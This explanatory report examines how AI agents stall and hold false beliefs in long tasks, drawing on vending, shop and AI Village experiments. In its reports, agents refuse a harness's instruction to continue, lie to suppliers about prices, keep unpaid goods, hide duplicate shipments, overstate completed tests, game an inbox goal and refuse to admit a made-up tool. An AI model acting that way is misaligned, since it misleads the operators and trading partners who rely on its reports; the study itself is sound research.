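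The study tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B, and another model graded their answers. Human participants scored higher. These are 2025 models, so their scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do now.

Luo and colleagues attribute the failures to two causes. One is a lack of basic abilities such as logical reasoning, memory management and reliable tool use. The other is *in-context locking*, in which an agent sticks to its first assumptions or habits and explores only a narrow range of familiar actions. For example, an agent that lands on C once and earns a point might write that C is worth one point, then plan only to collect points from C and never check the rule again.

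The paper describes eight types of visible error in its abstract and nine in its introduction. The categories came from reading the agents' transcripts, but a model judge helped classify the errors, so the distribution depends partly on that judge. A single run can also show both causes, since an agent with poor memory is more likely to keep an early mistake.

The paper uses *token entropy*, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, as statistical evidence for locking. For possible next tokens with probabilities *p*, the entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. It is 1 bit if a model gives two tokens a 50% chance each, but only about 0.08 bits if it gives one 99% and the other 1%. In GLM-4.5's runs, the median entropy fell over time, then rose a little near the end, when the model wrote its final answer.

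The paper says this drop in entropy confirms in-context locking, but it's weak evidence. Entropy should also fall when an agent has correctly worked out the rules, or when it keeps writing the same kind of tool command, whatever it believes. The evidence would be stronger if entropy fell further in runs that ended with wrong rules than in runs that ended with right ones.

A second experiment gave GLM-4.5 unlimited attempts and varied the number of hidden rules in the grid, each worth 20 points. The points in the table were calculated from the percentages.

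| Hidden rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible points | 34.4% | 14.1% | 9.4% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Points earned | 6.9 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Tool calls | 46 | 70 | 84 | 87 | 88 |

GLM-4.5 earned about the same number of points whether it had two rules to find or five, so its percentage fell because the maximum went up. It also made less than twice as many tool calls for five rules as for one, so it spent much less effort on each rule. Luo and colleagues conclude from the falling percentages that long tasks, not difficult rules, are the main obstacle, but the model may have stopped too early rather than lost track of a long investigation.

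Stopping early can't be the whole problem, though. In the full grid task, GLM-4.5's score peaked at 7.3 points with a budget of 125 steps and fell to 6.6 with 150. In the genetics laboratory, it did best with the smallest budget, 25 steps. DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly better there when it could stop at any time and made about 12 tool calls than when it had a fixed number of steps and made 71. The extra experiments evidently didn't help these models much, as we would expect if they kept testing the same few ideas.

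It did help to clear the whole conversation when the context window was nearly full and tell the agent to reread its notes. This need not contradict OpenAI's finding that a model does better when it keeps its reasoning. OpenAI also compacted long conversations, so neither method kept everything. Clearing the conversation helps if it mostly contains clutter and old mistakes, and hurts if it contains reasoning that the notes leave out.

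### Which of the five patterns remain

| Pattern | Without images (TextQuests) | Without a walkthrough (ARC-AGI-3) | With a shared or simpler harness (PokéAgent) | With invented rules and no images (UltraHorizon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation loop | Yes | Not reported | Wandering without a harness | Not reported |
| Persistent false belief | Yes, about past actions | Yes in spring 2026 | Yes, about progress in the game | Yes, about early assumptions |
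| Corrupted note | The models kept no notes | Not isolated | Not isolated | Not isolated |
| Goal fixation | Not reported | Yes in spring 2026 | GPT models kept to poor plans, which may overlap | Not isolated |
| Failure to change strategy | Yes, repeated old actions | Yes in spring 2026 | Yes | Yes |

Persistent false beliefs and the failure to change strategy appeared in all four benchmarks, so neither depends on poor vision or on prior knowledge of a particular game. Navigation loops persisted when images were removed, although better vision clearly helped in places such as Victory Road. There is less evidence on goal fixation. The best example is Opus 4.7 in an ARC-AGI-3 game, where it pursued changes in the top row of the screen that it mistook for progress.

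None of the benchmarks compared accurate notes with corrupted ones while keeping everything else the same, so they don't measure how much damage corrupted notes do. TextQuests shows only that a model can form a false memory without a corrupted note.

By late 2026, the strongest models had largely overcome these failures in ARC-AGI-3, at least when they could keep their reasoning. But even the longest UltraHorizon runs averaged only a little over 400 tool calls, whereas Opus 4.5 spent more than 50,000 steps in Silph Co. alone.

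## Simulated shops: Vending-Bench and MerchantBench

A simulated business can reveal stalls that would go unnoticed in a game, because an idle shop still has to pay rent and misses sales every day, while a player in *Pokémon Red* can stand in a cave for a week and lose nothing. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a vending machine for months of simulated time, with most runs using about 25 million tokens.

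### How the vending business works

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a machine with twelve slots. It searches the web for wholesalers and emails them, and another model writes their replies using facts about the real companies. The goods it orders reach its storage a few days later. The agent can't touch the machine, so it gives instructions to a *sub-agent*, which stocks the slots, sets prices and collects the cash, as a human worker might.

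The simulation gives each product a base level of sales, a reference price and a price elasticity (how strongly sales react to a change in price). Every day it adjusts the base level for the agent's price, the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of goods in the machine. None of the agent's tasks is hard by itself.

Using a tool moves the clock forward five minutes to five hours. The agent can also skip to the next morning, when it learns what it sold and whether it has new email. A run lasts 2,000 messages, but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

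The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. To make up for this, it has a scratchpad, a store of labelled facts and a database it can search by meaning. The token total is so high mainly because the model rereads its window at every turn. A thousand turns with a nearly full window use almost 30 million tokens.

The scores are now out of date. Each model had five runs, and its score was its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and OpenAI's o3-mini $907, while the one person who tried the task reached $844 in five hours. GPT-4o ended with $335, less than it started with. Sonnet's runs varied widely. In the worst it sold nothing, and in the best it tracked daily sales of each product and found that it sold more at weekends.

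### From a late delivery to the FBI

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. A wholesaler had confirmed an order and given an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, the model treated the goods as already in storage and told the sub-agent to stock the machine. But deliveries could arrive later in the day, so the sub-agent found nothing to stock and reported an error.

Claude decided the system had failed, when it could have waited for the email announcing the delivery or checked the storage again that afternoon. It also believed it would lose the business after ten days without a sale, but the actual limit was ten days of unpaid fees. It searched for an emergency contact, wrote to an "Executive Team" and, about 50 messages later, announced that the business was closing.

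The announcement had no effect in the simulation, which kept charging the $2 daily fee. Claude mistook the fee for theft and emailed the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center to report it. When the harness sent a reminder to continue its mission, Claude refused and wrote, "The business is dead". By its own count it still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days. The harness kept sending the same reminder and Claude kept refusing, so nearly two thirds of the run's 1,076 messages came after the first refusal.

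| What Claude believed or did | Evidence against it | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The order has arrived because its date has come | The delivery email had not come, and the sub-agent found no goods | A false belief, not yet persistent |
| The error means that the system has failed | The goods arrived later, though Claude may not have checked | Persistent false belief |
| Someone in charge has to fix the system | The support team it looked for did not exist | Goal fixation |
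| It sent more appeals, each more urgent | The earlier appeals had solved nothing | Failure to change strategy |
| The business has closed, so the fee is theft | The fee was a known cost and had never stopped | A second persistent false belief, built on the first |
| The mission is over | The harness kept telling it to continue | None of the five |

The error was probably in Sonnet's context window, which the model was filling with its own emails about the collapse. This resembles what Google calls context poisoning, since Sonnet's closure notice later became its reason for treating an ordinary fee as a crime. A corrupted note is a less likely cause, because Backlund and Petersson found that Sonnet never reread the long daily summaries it wrote in its scratchpad. A navigation loop was impossible because there was no map.

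Nothing like this refusal happened in the Pokémon runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet once wrote that the game might be broken, but it kept playing. Even its deliberate blackouts were attempts to reach the next city. In the vending business, Claude abandoned the goal and refused to use tools. The simulation's clock moves only when the agent acts, so the refusal also prevented any new sale or delivery that could have shown Claude it was wrong.

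The escalation is also new. A player stuck at a cave wall has nobody to complain to, but a business has suppliers, managers and authorities. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods had arrived, and accused the wholesaler of keeping its $272.50. It then sent threats every day, shortening its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second.

Other models made the same mistake about the delivery but reacted differently. In its worst run, o3-mini tried to find someone who could resolve the problem, and later began writing tool names as ordinary text instead of calling the tools. It used no tools for about 1,300 messages while writing that it was moving on to the next day. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money.

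Gemini 2.0 Flash eventually recovered, but it was still stuck more than 700 messages after declaring, at message 245, that the business had failed. It then began narrating its situation as a story in which the agent listlessly checked its inbox. On rereading a delivery email, it noticed that the email was dated after its attempt to stock the machine, so it tried again and made some sales.

The simulation is partly at fault, because so many models misread the arrival date. Giving the hour of delivery might have prevented the first mistake in many of these runs. But it would not have made the models better at recovering from a small setback, and they could go wrong even without a late delivery. In another run, Sonnet had not understood how to stock the machine, blamed its poor sales on the location, and began looking into permits for a new location.

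### Did the agents run out of memory?

Backlund and Petersson checked whether the agents broke down when their context windows filled up. For nine models, they compared the average day the window filled up with the average day sales stopped.

| Model | Window full | Sales stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Day 51 | Day 102 |
| o3-mini | Day 52 | Day 86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Day 33 | Day 35 |
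| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Day 32 | Day 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Day 111 | Day 25 |

Across all nine models the correlation was only 0.167. Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input can't be the whole explanation for the breakdowns.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the correlation is poor evidence for it. The correlation depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro and rises to about 0.81 without that model. Even a correlation that high wouldn't show that full windows cause breakdowns. A model that writes a lot each day fills its window on an earlier day and gets through fewer days before its 2,000 messages run out, so the two dates would tend to move together anyway.

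The gaps for individual models are more convincing. Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling, on average, long before their context windows filled, while Sonnet and o3-mini kept selling for more than a month after theirs did. This rules out the simple explanation that an agent works well until its window fills and then fails.

Long contexts may still harm performance before they are full. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which simulates a year on a Chinese online marketplace, cites earlier research showing that models get worse well before their windows overflow. Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with more memory did worse. This result comes from one weak model, with five runs per setting. It is consistent with Google's remark about Gemini repeating itself past 100,000 tokens, although the windows here were much smaller.

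Forgetting could still explain some breakdowns. Once the context window is full, every new message pushes out an old one, and the agent may not need the lost fact until weeks later. A breakdown on day 102 could therefore come from something that disappeared on day 60. Averages can't show this delayed effect. Backlund and Petersson also list forgotten orders among the causes of failure. To test this explanation, someone would have to check whether the evidence against the agent's belief was still in its window at each breakdown.

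In its failed run, Sonnet almost certainly had some of the information it needed in context, because the sub-agent's error report came straight after the order to stock the machine. Sonnet misinterpreted that report. The text-adventure players who misplaced the matchbook also had a correct record in view. More memory helps an agent that has lost a fact it needs, but it wouldn't have helped Sonnet here.

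### Vending-Bench 2: from breakdowns to bad bargains

Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, has since replaced the benchmark with *Vending-Bench 2*, in which the agent runs the machine for a full year and its score is its final bank balance. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent by asking unreasonable prices or switching the goods. Deliveries may be late, reliable suppliers can go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders than before. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

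By November 15, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was ahead of the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra, according to a short Chinese report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The September figures below come from the leaderboard and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance | Reported (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | November |
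| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | September |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | September |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | September |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | September |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | September |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | September |

Total breakdowns seem to have disappeared among the leading models. Andon Labs reports that the best ones use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse. The spread of the scores also suggests this. If one of a model's five runs had ended with nothing, the margin of error on its average would be at least a fifth of that average. None of the top ten models in September had a margin that large. GPT-6 Astra's was $1,074, or about 7% of its average. A run could still have stalled for a month and recovered without showing up in these figures.

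Weaker models are harder to judge. Grok 4.3 lost nearly all its starting money, finishing with an average of $35, but it could have either overpaid dishonest suppliers or broken down.

The leading models now differ mostly in how well they do business. The best get good prices by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers. Fable 5.2 came twelfth because its orders were too small for wholesale prices and it bargained so weakly that it paid about 40% more for the same goods. 新智元 also mentions poor memory.

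Fable 5.2 knew it was in a test and recalled details of the original paper, such as the elasticity and reference price of each product. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected that this was staged, and it thought customer complaints were test questions. It was partly right, because the designers did put bankruptcies and refund demands into the simulation. But recognising the test didn't help it decide how much to order. Andon Labs thinks the model's reluctance to take risks explains only part of the poor result.

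The September runs had problems other than stalls. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged about 20% less than the real price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. Andon Labs says that models misremember prices all the time, and it counts a false price as a lie only if the model had the true one in its context or made the number up on purpose. A wrong price in an agent's notes could still cost the agent money for as long as it relied on the note.

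Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, according to a summary of the benchmark by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. That is nearly four times Gemini 4 Carbon's balance, though nobody has earned that much by playing.

### MerchantBench: stalls without a loop

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) has agents run an online shop for 365 simulated days. The simulation uses data from 98,843 real products on 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace. The agent starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a deposit of 1,000 yuan, and can list up to 50 products at a time. It keeps no stock. When a customer orders something, the shop buys it from the supplier at once and gets paid later, so a popular product can use up the agent's cash. Refunds and bad reviews may arrive many days after the decision that caused them.

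The agent gets a turn every 12 simulated hours and can use 26 tools to find products, set prices and follow orders. Shi and colleagues ran eight models three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 48 runs. The ReAct harness offers little beyond the shop's own tools. The Hermes harness adds code execution, planning, longer-term memory and written procedures that the agent can revise.

The best combination was Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, which finished with 27.3% of the average assets of three human participants, none of whom had run an online shop before. Shi and colleagues also wrote a simple program that removed products with supplier problems or no sales for a week and replaced them with products from a daily market report. It beat six of the 16 combinations.

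| Operator | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Turns with any action in the quietest 30 days | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 217.6 | 100% | 8,311 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59.5 | 22% | 1,366 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52.9 | 66% | 4,831 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40.9 | 99% | 7,257 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Hermes | 35.6 | 32% | 1,138 |
| Simple program | 24.5 | 100% | 3,236 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, ReAct | 20.7 | 11% | 815 |

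Many of the agents did less and less as the year went on. In ReAct, Qwen3.7-Max took some effective action in 68% of its turns in the first quarter but only 23% in the last. In its quietest month, it used the shop's tools in about seven turns out of 60. The range of its work also narrowed. Checks for supplier problems rose from 14% to 34% of its tool calls, while it did little to find new products, change prices or work out why something wasn't selling.

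In this kind of stall, the agent still gets its turns but ends most of them without doing anything, so there is no visible loop. The Pokémon harnesses required a command at every step, so a stuck model kept walking and viewers could see it going in circles. A critic that looks for repeated events might miss an agent that has mostly stopped acting.

The original Vending-Bench showed signs of the same problem. All the models used fewer tools as time went on, and o3-mini spent long periods doing little more than waiting. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, sales didn't rise. The agent got stuck waiting for the next day, perhaps because nothing forced it to sell.

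A well-stocked shop can run for a while by itself, so doing nothing isn't always a mistake. But in MerchantBench, a shop neglected for long loses sales. A new listing becomes more visible to customers for 14 days, and then its visibility declines. From then on, a listing that is *a* days old has 0.10 + 0.90*e*^(−0.0092(*a* − 14)) of its peak visibility, or about 46% at 114 days. Demand also changes with the seasons, so the agent has to keep replacing products to maintain its sales.

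Inactivity doesn't explain the whole gap between the models and the people. GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct was active almost all year and made nearly as many tool calls as the human participants, yet it earned less than a fifth as much, and the best combination was often idle. The people got 12.5% of their orders wrong, compared with 9.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Hermes, but they sold far more. They also moved to more expensive products as their cash grew, while several models kept to much the same prices. The people used a dashboard, which may have made the shop easier to follow.

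Better tools raised profits but did not reduce inactivity. Final assets were 53% higher on average in Hermes than in ReAct, but the average share of active turns in the quietest month was slightly lower (39% versus 43%). GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell by a third. Some of this inactivity could be efficiency, since an agent with good notes and procedures may need fewer actions to get the same result.

In one Hermes run, Kimi K2.6 gave up on day 104. It decided that the shop could not recover, although it still had useful things to try, and took no action in 355 of its remaining 523 turns. This resembles Sonnet's refusal to run the vending machine, but is less dramatic. Kimi's belief was also false, and it could have tested it easily by listing a few new products.

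Two other false beliefs lasted for very different lengths of time. On day 282, with 83 days left, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the simulation as ending on day 285 and stopped filling empty places in its shop. It corrected the mistake after day 285 passed. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly inferred that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest, but demand for each product was independent. Its shop shrank from 47 listings on day 54 to three on day 322.

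Claude took some care with its notes, using the memory tool 261 times across its three Hermes runs and labelling its ideas as validated or rejected. But while a mistaken belief about the end date is bound to be proved wrong on a particular day, Claude could explain a month of poor sales by saying that it had not yet removed enough products. It could have tested this explanation by removing a few listings, predicting how much sales of the others should rise, and putting the listings back if they didn't.

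## Agents among real people and websites: Project Vend and the AI Village

Claude Opus 4.8 could run down its simulated shop for most of a year because nobody was there to tell it that its theory was wrong. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent that ran a real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The AI Village has given groups of agents their own computers and open-ended goals since April 2025. In both projects, people could correct the agents. The agents could also drop a task and do something else, which is much harder for a model whose only controls are a game's buttons.

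### The discounts that came back

The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for paying. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that got lost in Mt. Moon, chose the stock and set the prices under the name Claudius. It talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service, and kept notes. Staff from Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, restocked the shelves and played the part of the wholesaler.

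Customers soon found they could talk Claudius into discounts. It handed out codes, lowered prices it had already quoted and gave some things away, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point. After more discussion it said it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

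Claudius failed to change its strategy, even though it had already agreed to the right one. Anthropic doesn't report whether Claudius wrote the decision in its notes. If Claudius didn't, it may have had no record of it when the next customer asked for a discount. If it did, it ignored a correct note, as happened with the wall in Mt. Moon.

Anthropic suspects a third cause, that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to give people what they asked for. Better notes would help with the first cause but not much with this one, because every customer who asks for a discount triggers the same habit. Anthropic later found that stronger instructions reduced unwise discounts. This fits either explanation, because instructions stay in the model's context and can also counteract a habit.

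### The agent that believed it was a person

On the afternoon of March 31, 2025, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that there was no such person, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it wrote that it had gone to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address, to sign its contract. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

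Claudius had plenty of evidence against this. Its standing instructions described it as a digital agent that could have people at Andon Labs do physical work for it. Anthropic employees told it that a language model can't wear clothes or carry a parcel. Claudius reacted with alarm and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

Then Claudius noticed that the date was April 1. Its notes described a meeting with security that never took place. According to the notes, Claudius learned there that, as an April Fool's joke, someone had modified it to believe it was a person. It gave the staff this explanation and went back to running the shop.

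A corrupted note seems to have helped end a false belief, the reverse of what happened in Mt. Moon. The invented meeting let Claudius drop the belief without concluding that it had made a mistake. But the note could have caused trouble later, because an agent that read it might conclude that Anthropic staff had tampered with the agent for fun. Anthropic doesn't understand what set off the episode or how Claudius recovered, so the date and the note may have mattered less than they appear to. The episode lasted less than a day, much shorter than most of the stalls in Pokémon.

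### A supervisor with the same blind spots

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a more successful shop. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the older model. Claudius got a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks when it lost money became rare.

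Anthropic also gave Claudius a supervisor, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets. Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Adding the supervisor had mixed effects.

| Type of concession | Change under the supervisor |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down by about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. It allowed fewer of the concessions that Anthropic had complained about, but more of other kinds that gave up the whole price of an item instead of part of it. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite Cash's supervision.

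Cash also went along with some of Claudius's mistakes. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price. Both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. On some nights the two agents exchanged ecstatic messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic attributes their shared blind spots to both running on the same model. The critic that confirmed Claude's error in Mt. Moon had a similar weakness.

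A supervising agent can also treat a small delay as a crisis. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), which covers seven vending machines in several offices, describes a supervisor running on Claude Sonnet 4 that was waiting for staff to handle some refunds. After about 30 minutes without a reply, it wrote that its empire had been annihilated and created many useless notes and tasks in the same language. Andon Labs found that agents used the most extravagant language when writing to each other, and that in extreme cases the sense of urgency kept them from using their tools efficiently.

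Procedures worked better. Anthropic made Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waiting times. These checks gave Claudius information from outside the conversation, whereas Cash mostly had Claudius's account to go on and the same habits of judgement. Anthropic couldn't measure the effect of the procedures alone, because the models and tools were also changing and employees were getting tired of asking for deals.

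A simple question from a person could also help. In another case from Andon Labs, an agent held a "Happy Hour" in which it sold everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It did not work out the cost while customers were praising the offer. When someone asked whether it could afford this, the agent estimated that the goods would cost about $493,345, against $40 in revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

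By June 2026, the experiment had led to AI-run stores and cafés, according to *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

### A contact list that never existed

Claudius mostly worked with copies of the same model, but in the AI Village, run by the non-profit Sage, models from competing companies work together. Each agent has a computer, internet access and a Google account, and they all share a group chat. Kozobarich explains in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that after every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and that it summarises the file when it gets too long. The Village started with four agents working two hours a day, and by 2026 it had 27 working eight hours a day.

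In May 2025 the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. OpenAI's o3, which was supposed to find a venue, invented a budget and a phone. It then invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. Claude thought it was being told to create a file with the list's name, and made an empty one.

All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, though people repeatedly told them it had never existed, according to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its inbox and produced one made up of the agents themselves and the project's help desk. o3 reported digital fingerprints for files that didn't exist, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), a machine-written log on Sage's website.

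Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* puts the time lost at more than eight hours, which matches four days of two-hour sessions. The false memory may have lasted longer than the search. The list first appears in the log on day 63 of the Village, and on day 73 a staff member was still telling the agents that they had all saved a hallucination about lost sign-ups to memory.

Each agent had this persistent false belief in its memory and could also read about it in the chat. The empty file made things worse because it had the right name and looked like a list that someone had lost. If one agent had corrected its memory, the others could soon have convinced it again.

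Using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google was not enough to catch the mistake. The other three agents had heard about the list only from o3, directly or indirectly, and AI Village notes that they tended to take such statements at face value. Asking who had seen a name on the list would have been a useful check.

The agents eventually accepted that the list didn't exist, though AI Village doesn't explain what persuaded them. Staff had also told them to stop looking for venues and choose a park. Twenty-three people came to the event on June 18.

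Human correction doesn't always work. In one incident, Kozobarich reports, agents spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated, then took a human's correction for gaslighting. They treated the long search in their logs as evidence that the document had existed. During a later game in which some agents were secretly saboteurs, the others voted out an agent that had had a technical failure. An administrator confirmed the failure the next day, but one agent still recorded in its memory that the expelled agent had falsely claimed technical problems.

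Summaries make such errors harder to remove, because they tend to keep a claim and drop the doubts about it. In late 2025 the agents built a tool to help people find benefits they could claim, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic rejection. The agents recorded this as proof of interest, and by the end of the campaign they were telling people that Heifer used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

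Messages between agents can also help. In a contest to win as many video games as possible, agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored higher. When Sage repeated the contest without shared messages, the agents stayed with the first game they tried. Sharing information helped here because a game's score provided a check that the mailing list lacked.

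### Misclicks recorded as bugs

For more than a year, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept returning to the false belief that its own mistakes were system errors. In summer 2025, when the agents competed to sell merchandise online, Gemini spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It recorded these misclicks in its memory as system errors, so it expected the next one to be a system error too. It finally published a plea for help, calling itself trapped by "catastrophic system failures". Carrigan quotes the plea in *The coming deluge of desperate messages from trapped LLMs*.

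Sage's staff fixed the agent's computer and talked to the agent until its messages became calmer. According to AI Village, the breakdown had started after Sage closed the chat to human visitors. Closing the chat may have removed people who would have pointed out the misclicks, but the online store was also a new and difficult task for an agent that was bad at using a mouse.

The belief came back in a different form. In *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, Kozobarich and Horwitz describe a week in which Gemini led the other agents in documenting 26 bugs. In December 2025 the Village's director told them that most of these were user error. Gemini wrote in its memory that the failures it had named had come from its own mistakes. Soon after, it entered a chess tournament, reported "game-breaking bugs" and dropped out to become the tournament's historian.

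The newer Gemini 3 Pro didn't accept the director's correction and asked for a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs. This was a sensible test, and the volunteer couldn't reproduce them. But Gemini 3 Pro then recorded that it had disproved the bugs through its own testing, and left out that the director had corrected it. The conclusion was right, but its notes would give it no reason to trust the director's next warning about a misclick.

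The Claude agents began to doubt their computers too, and sometimes stopped attempting tasks they could probably have done. Kozobarich and Horwitz are outside observers who call their account unscientific, but Tekofsky also found that Gemini's complaints made other agents distrust their computers.

By June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro believed that an adversary was blocking its network connection. On June 22, Sage asked the other agents to help. According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), another machine-written log, GPT-5.4 checked the connection directly, and the page that Gemini needed loaded normally. Claude Opus 4.6 explained that the blocked connections Gemini had found were ordinary firewall behaviour. Gemini then fetched a web page from the command line and simulated installing software. Both tests succeeded, and it withdrew its theory.

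AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the breakthrough came nine minutes after the intervention began, though the log's timestamps suggest it may have taken longer. Gemini could have run the same tests weeks earlier. Other agents had helped spread its earlier beliefs about bugs, but the other agents this time were mostly newer models, and they looked for evidence that didn't come from Gemini.

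A week later Gemini's memory still contained the correction. Gemini accepted new goals again, but it now blamed bugs instead of an adversary and was no better at the tasks. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a machine-written history that runs to November 2026, says the retraction didn't last long. That month Gemini reported that a website's search and filters were completely broken, then admitted that its own testing was at fault.

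The intervention removed Gemini's false explanation for its misclicks but didn't stop the misclicks, so Gemini had to explain each new one. Its long memory may also have made it more likely to blame the computer. Tekofsky points out that the Village has only one instance of each model, so nobody knows whether a fresh Gemini would develop the same belief. Sage could test this by giving the same tasks to a fresh copy and to one with the old memory file, and comparing how often each reported a bug.

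### When a stall looks like work

Gemini's two weeks of misclicks were easy to notice because the store had no products in it. Many stalls in the Village were less obvious because an agent can always find something else to do. The examples below come from Tekofsky and from AI Digest's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* and machine-written histories, including *DeepSeek News Wire*.

| Agent | Assigned work | What it did | Progress on the assigned work |
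|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | Various Village goals | Filled 856 rows of a spreadsheet | Neglected for weeks |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Complete benchmark tests | Reported more than 50 completed | Only a fraction completed |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | A forecasting project | Wrote programs to watch for a link from GPT-5 | The link never came |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2026) | Play a text adventure | Documented 58 hostile "attacks" | No games played |

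o3's spreadsheets were a form of goal fixation, and GPT-5 had the same habit. Each new row looked like progress, and o3 often filled gaps with made-up data that it later took for real. DeepSeek's programs ran correctly, but it would have done better to ask GPT-5 for the link or find another source.

Such stalls are visible in a game because the agent can't change what counts as progress. Claude could not reach the next gym by writing that it had cleared Mt. Moon. In the Village, however, the agent often decides for itself whether it has finished. Gemini 3 Pro, asked to empty its inbox, archived every email at once, which met the goal without dealing with any of the messages.

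When a goal has several parts, it is easy for an agent to finish only the simplest one. In November 2025 the agents had to start a Substack newsletter and "join the blogosphere". They all set up a newsletter, but their efforts to join the blogosphere were less consistent, according to *The Best Lack All Conviction*. An agent that reports only on setting up the newsletter can appear to have met the whole goal.

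Changing goals every few weeks can also hide a stall. In 2025, Sage assigned a new goal every one to four weeks, so an agent stuck on one goal could move on with everyone else. Opus 4.5 was not given a new game when it got stuck in Silph Co. If the Pokémon harness had given it one after two weeks, nobody would have known how long it could stay stuck there.

A correction may also change what an agent does without changing what it believes. At one of Andon Labs' shops, GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart. An employee challenged the claim several times, and GPT-5 responded with a name for the tool and a list of its inputs. When the employee threatened to replace the model, it agreed to stop using the tool but never admitted that the tool didn't exist. This stopped the trouble for the moment, but GPT-5 could easily have repeated the claim later.

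Dropping a task is often the right decision. The agents found people for their event only after they gave up looking for a venue, and Opus 4.5 got into Erika's gym after leaving it for a while. But dropping a task hides that the agent is stuck if the agent doesn't record the task as unfinished, or replaces it with one that is easier to count. One remedy is for someone other than the agent to choose the measure of progress in advance, such as the number of products listed or games completed.

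Outside measures can mislead as well. The agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025 but only $510 in 2026, although the later models were more capable. Tekofsky, in *More capable AI, less money raised*, mainly blames low interest among human viewers, who had been the main donors in 2025. Kozobarich adds that the agents put more work into proving the campaign was trustworthy than into reaching donors, partly because their rules barred them from contacting strangers. The total alone doesn't show whether a campaign stalled or had few viewers.

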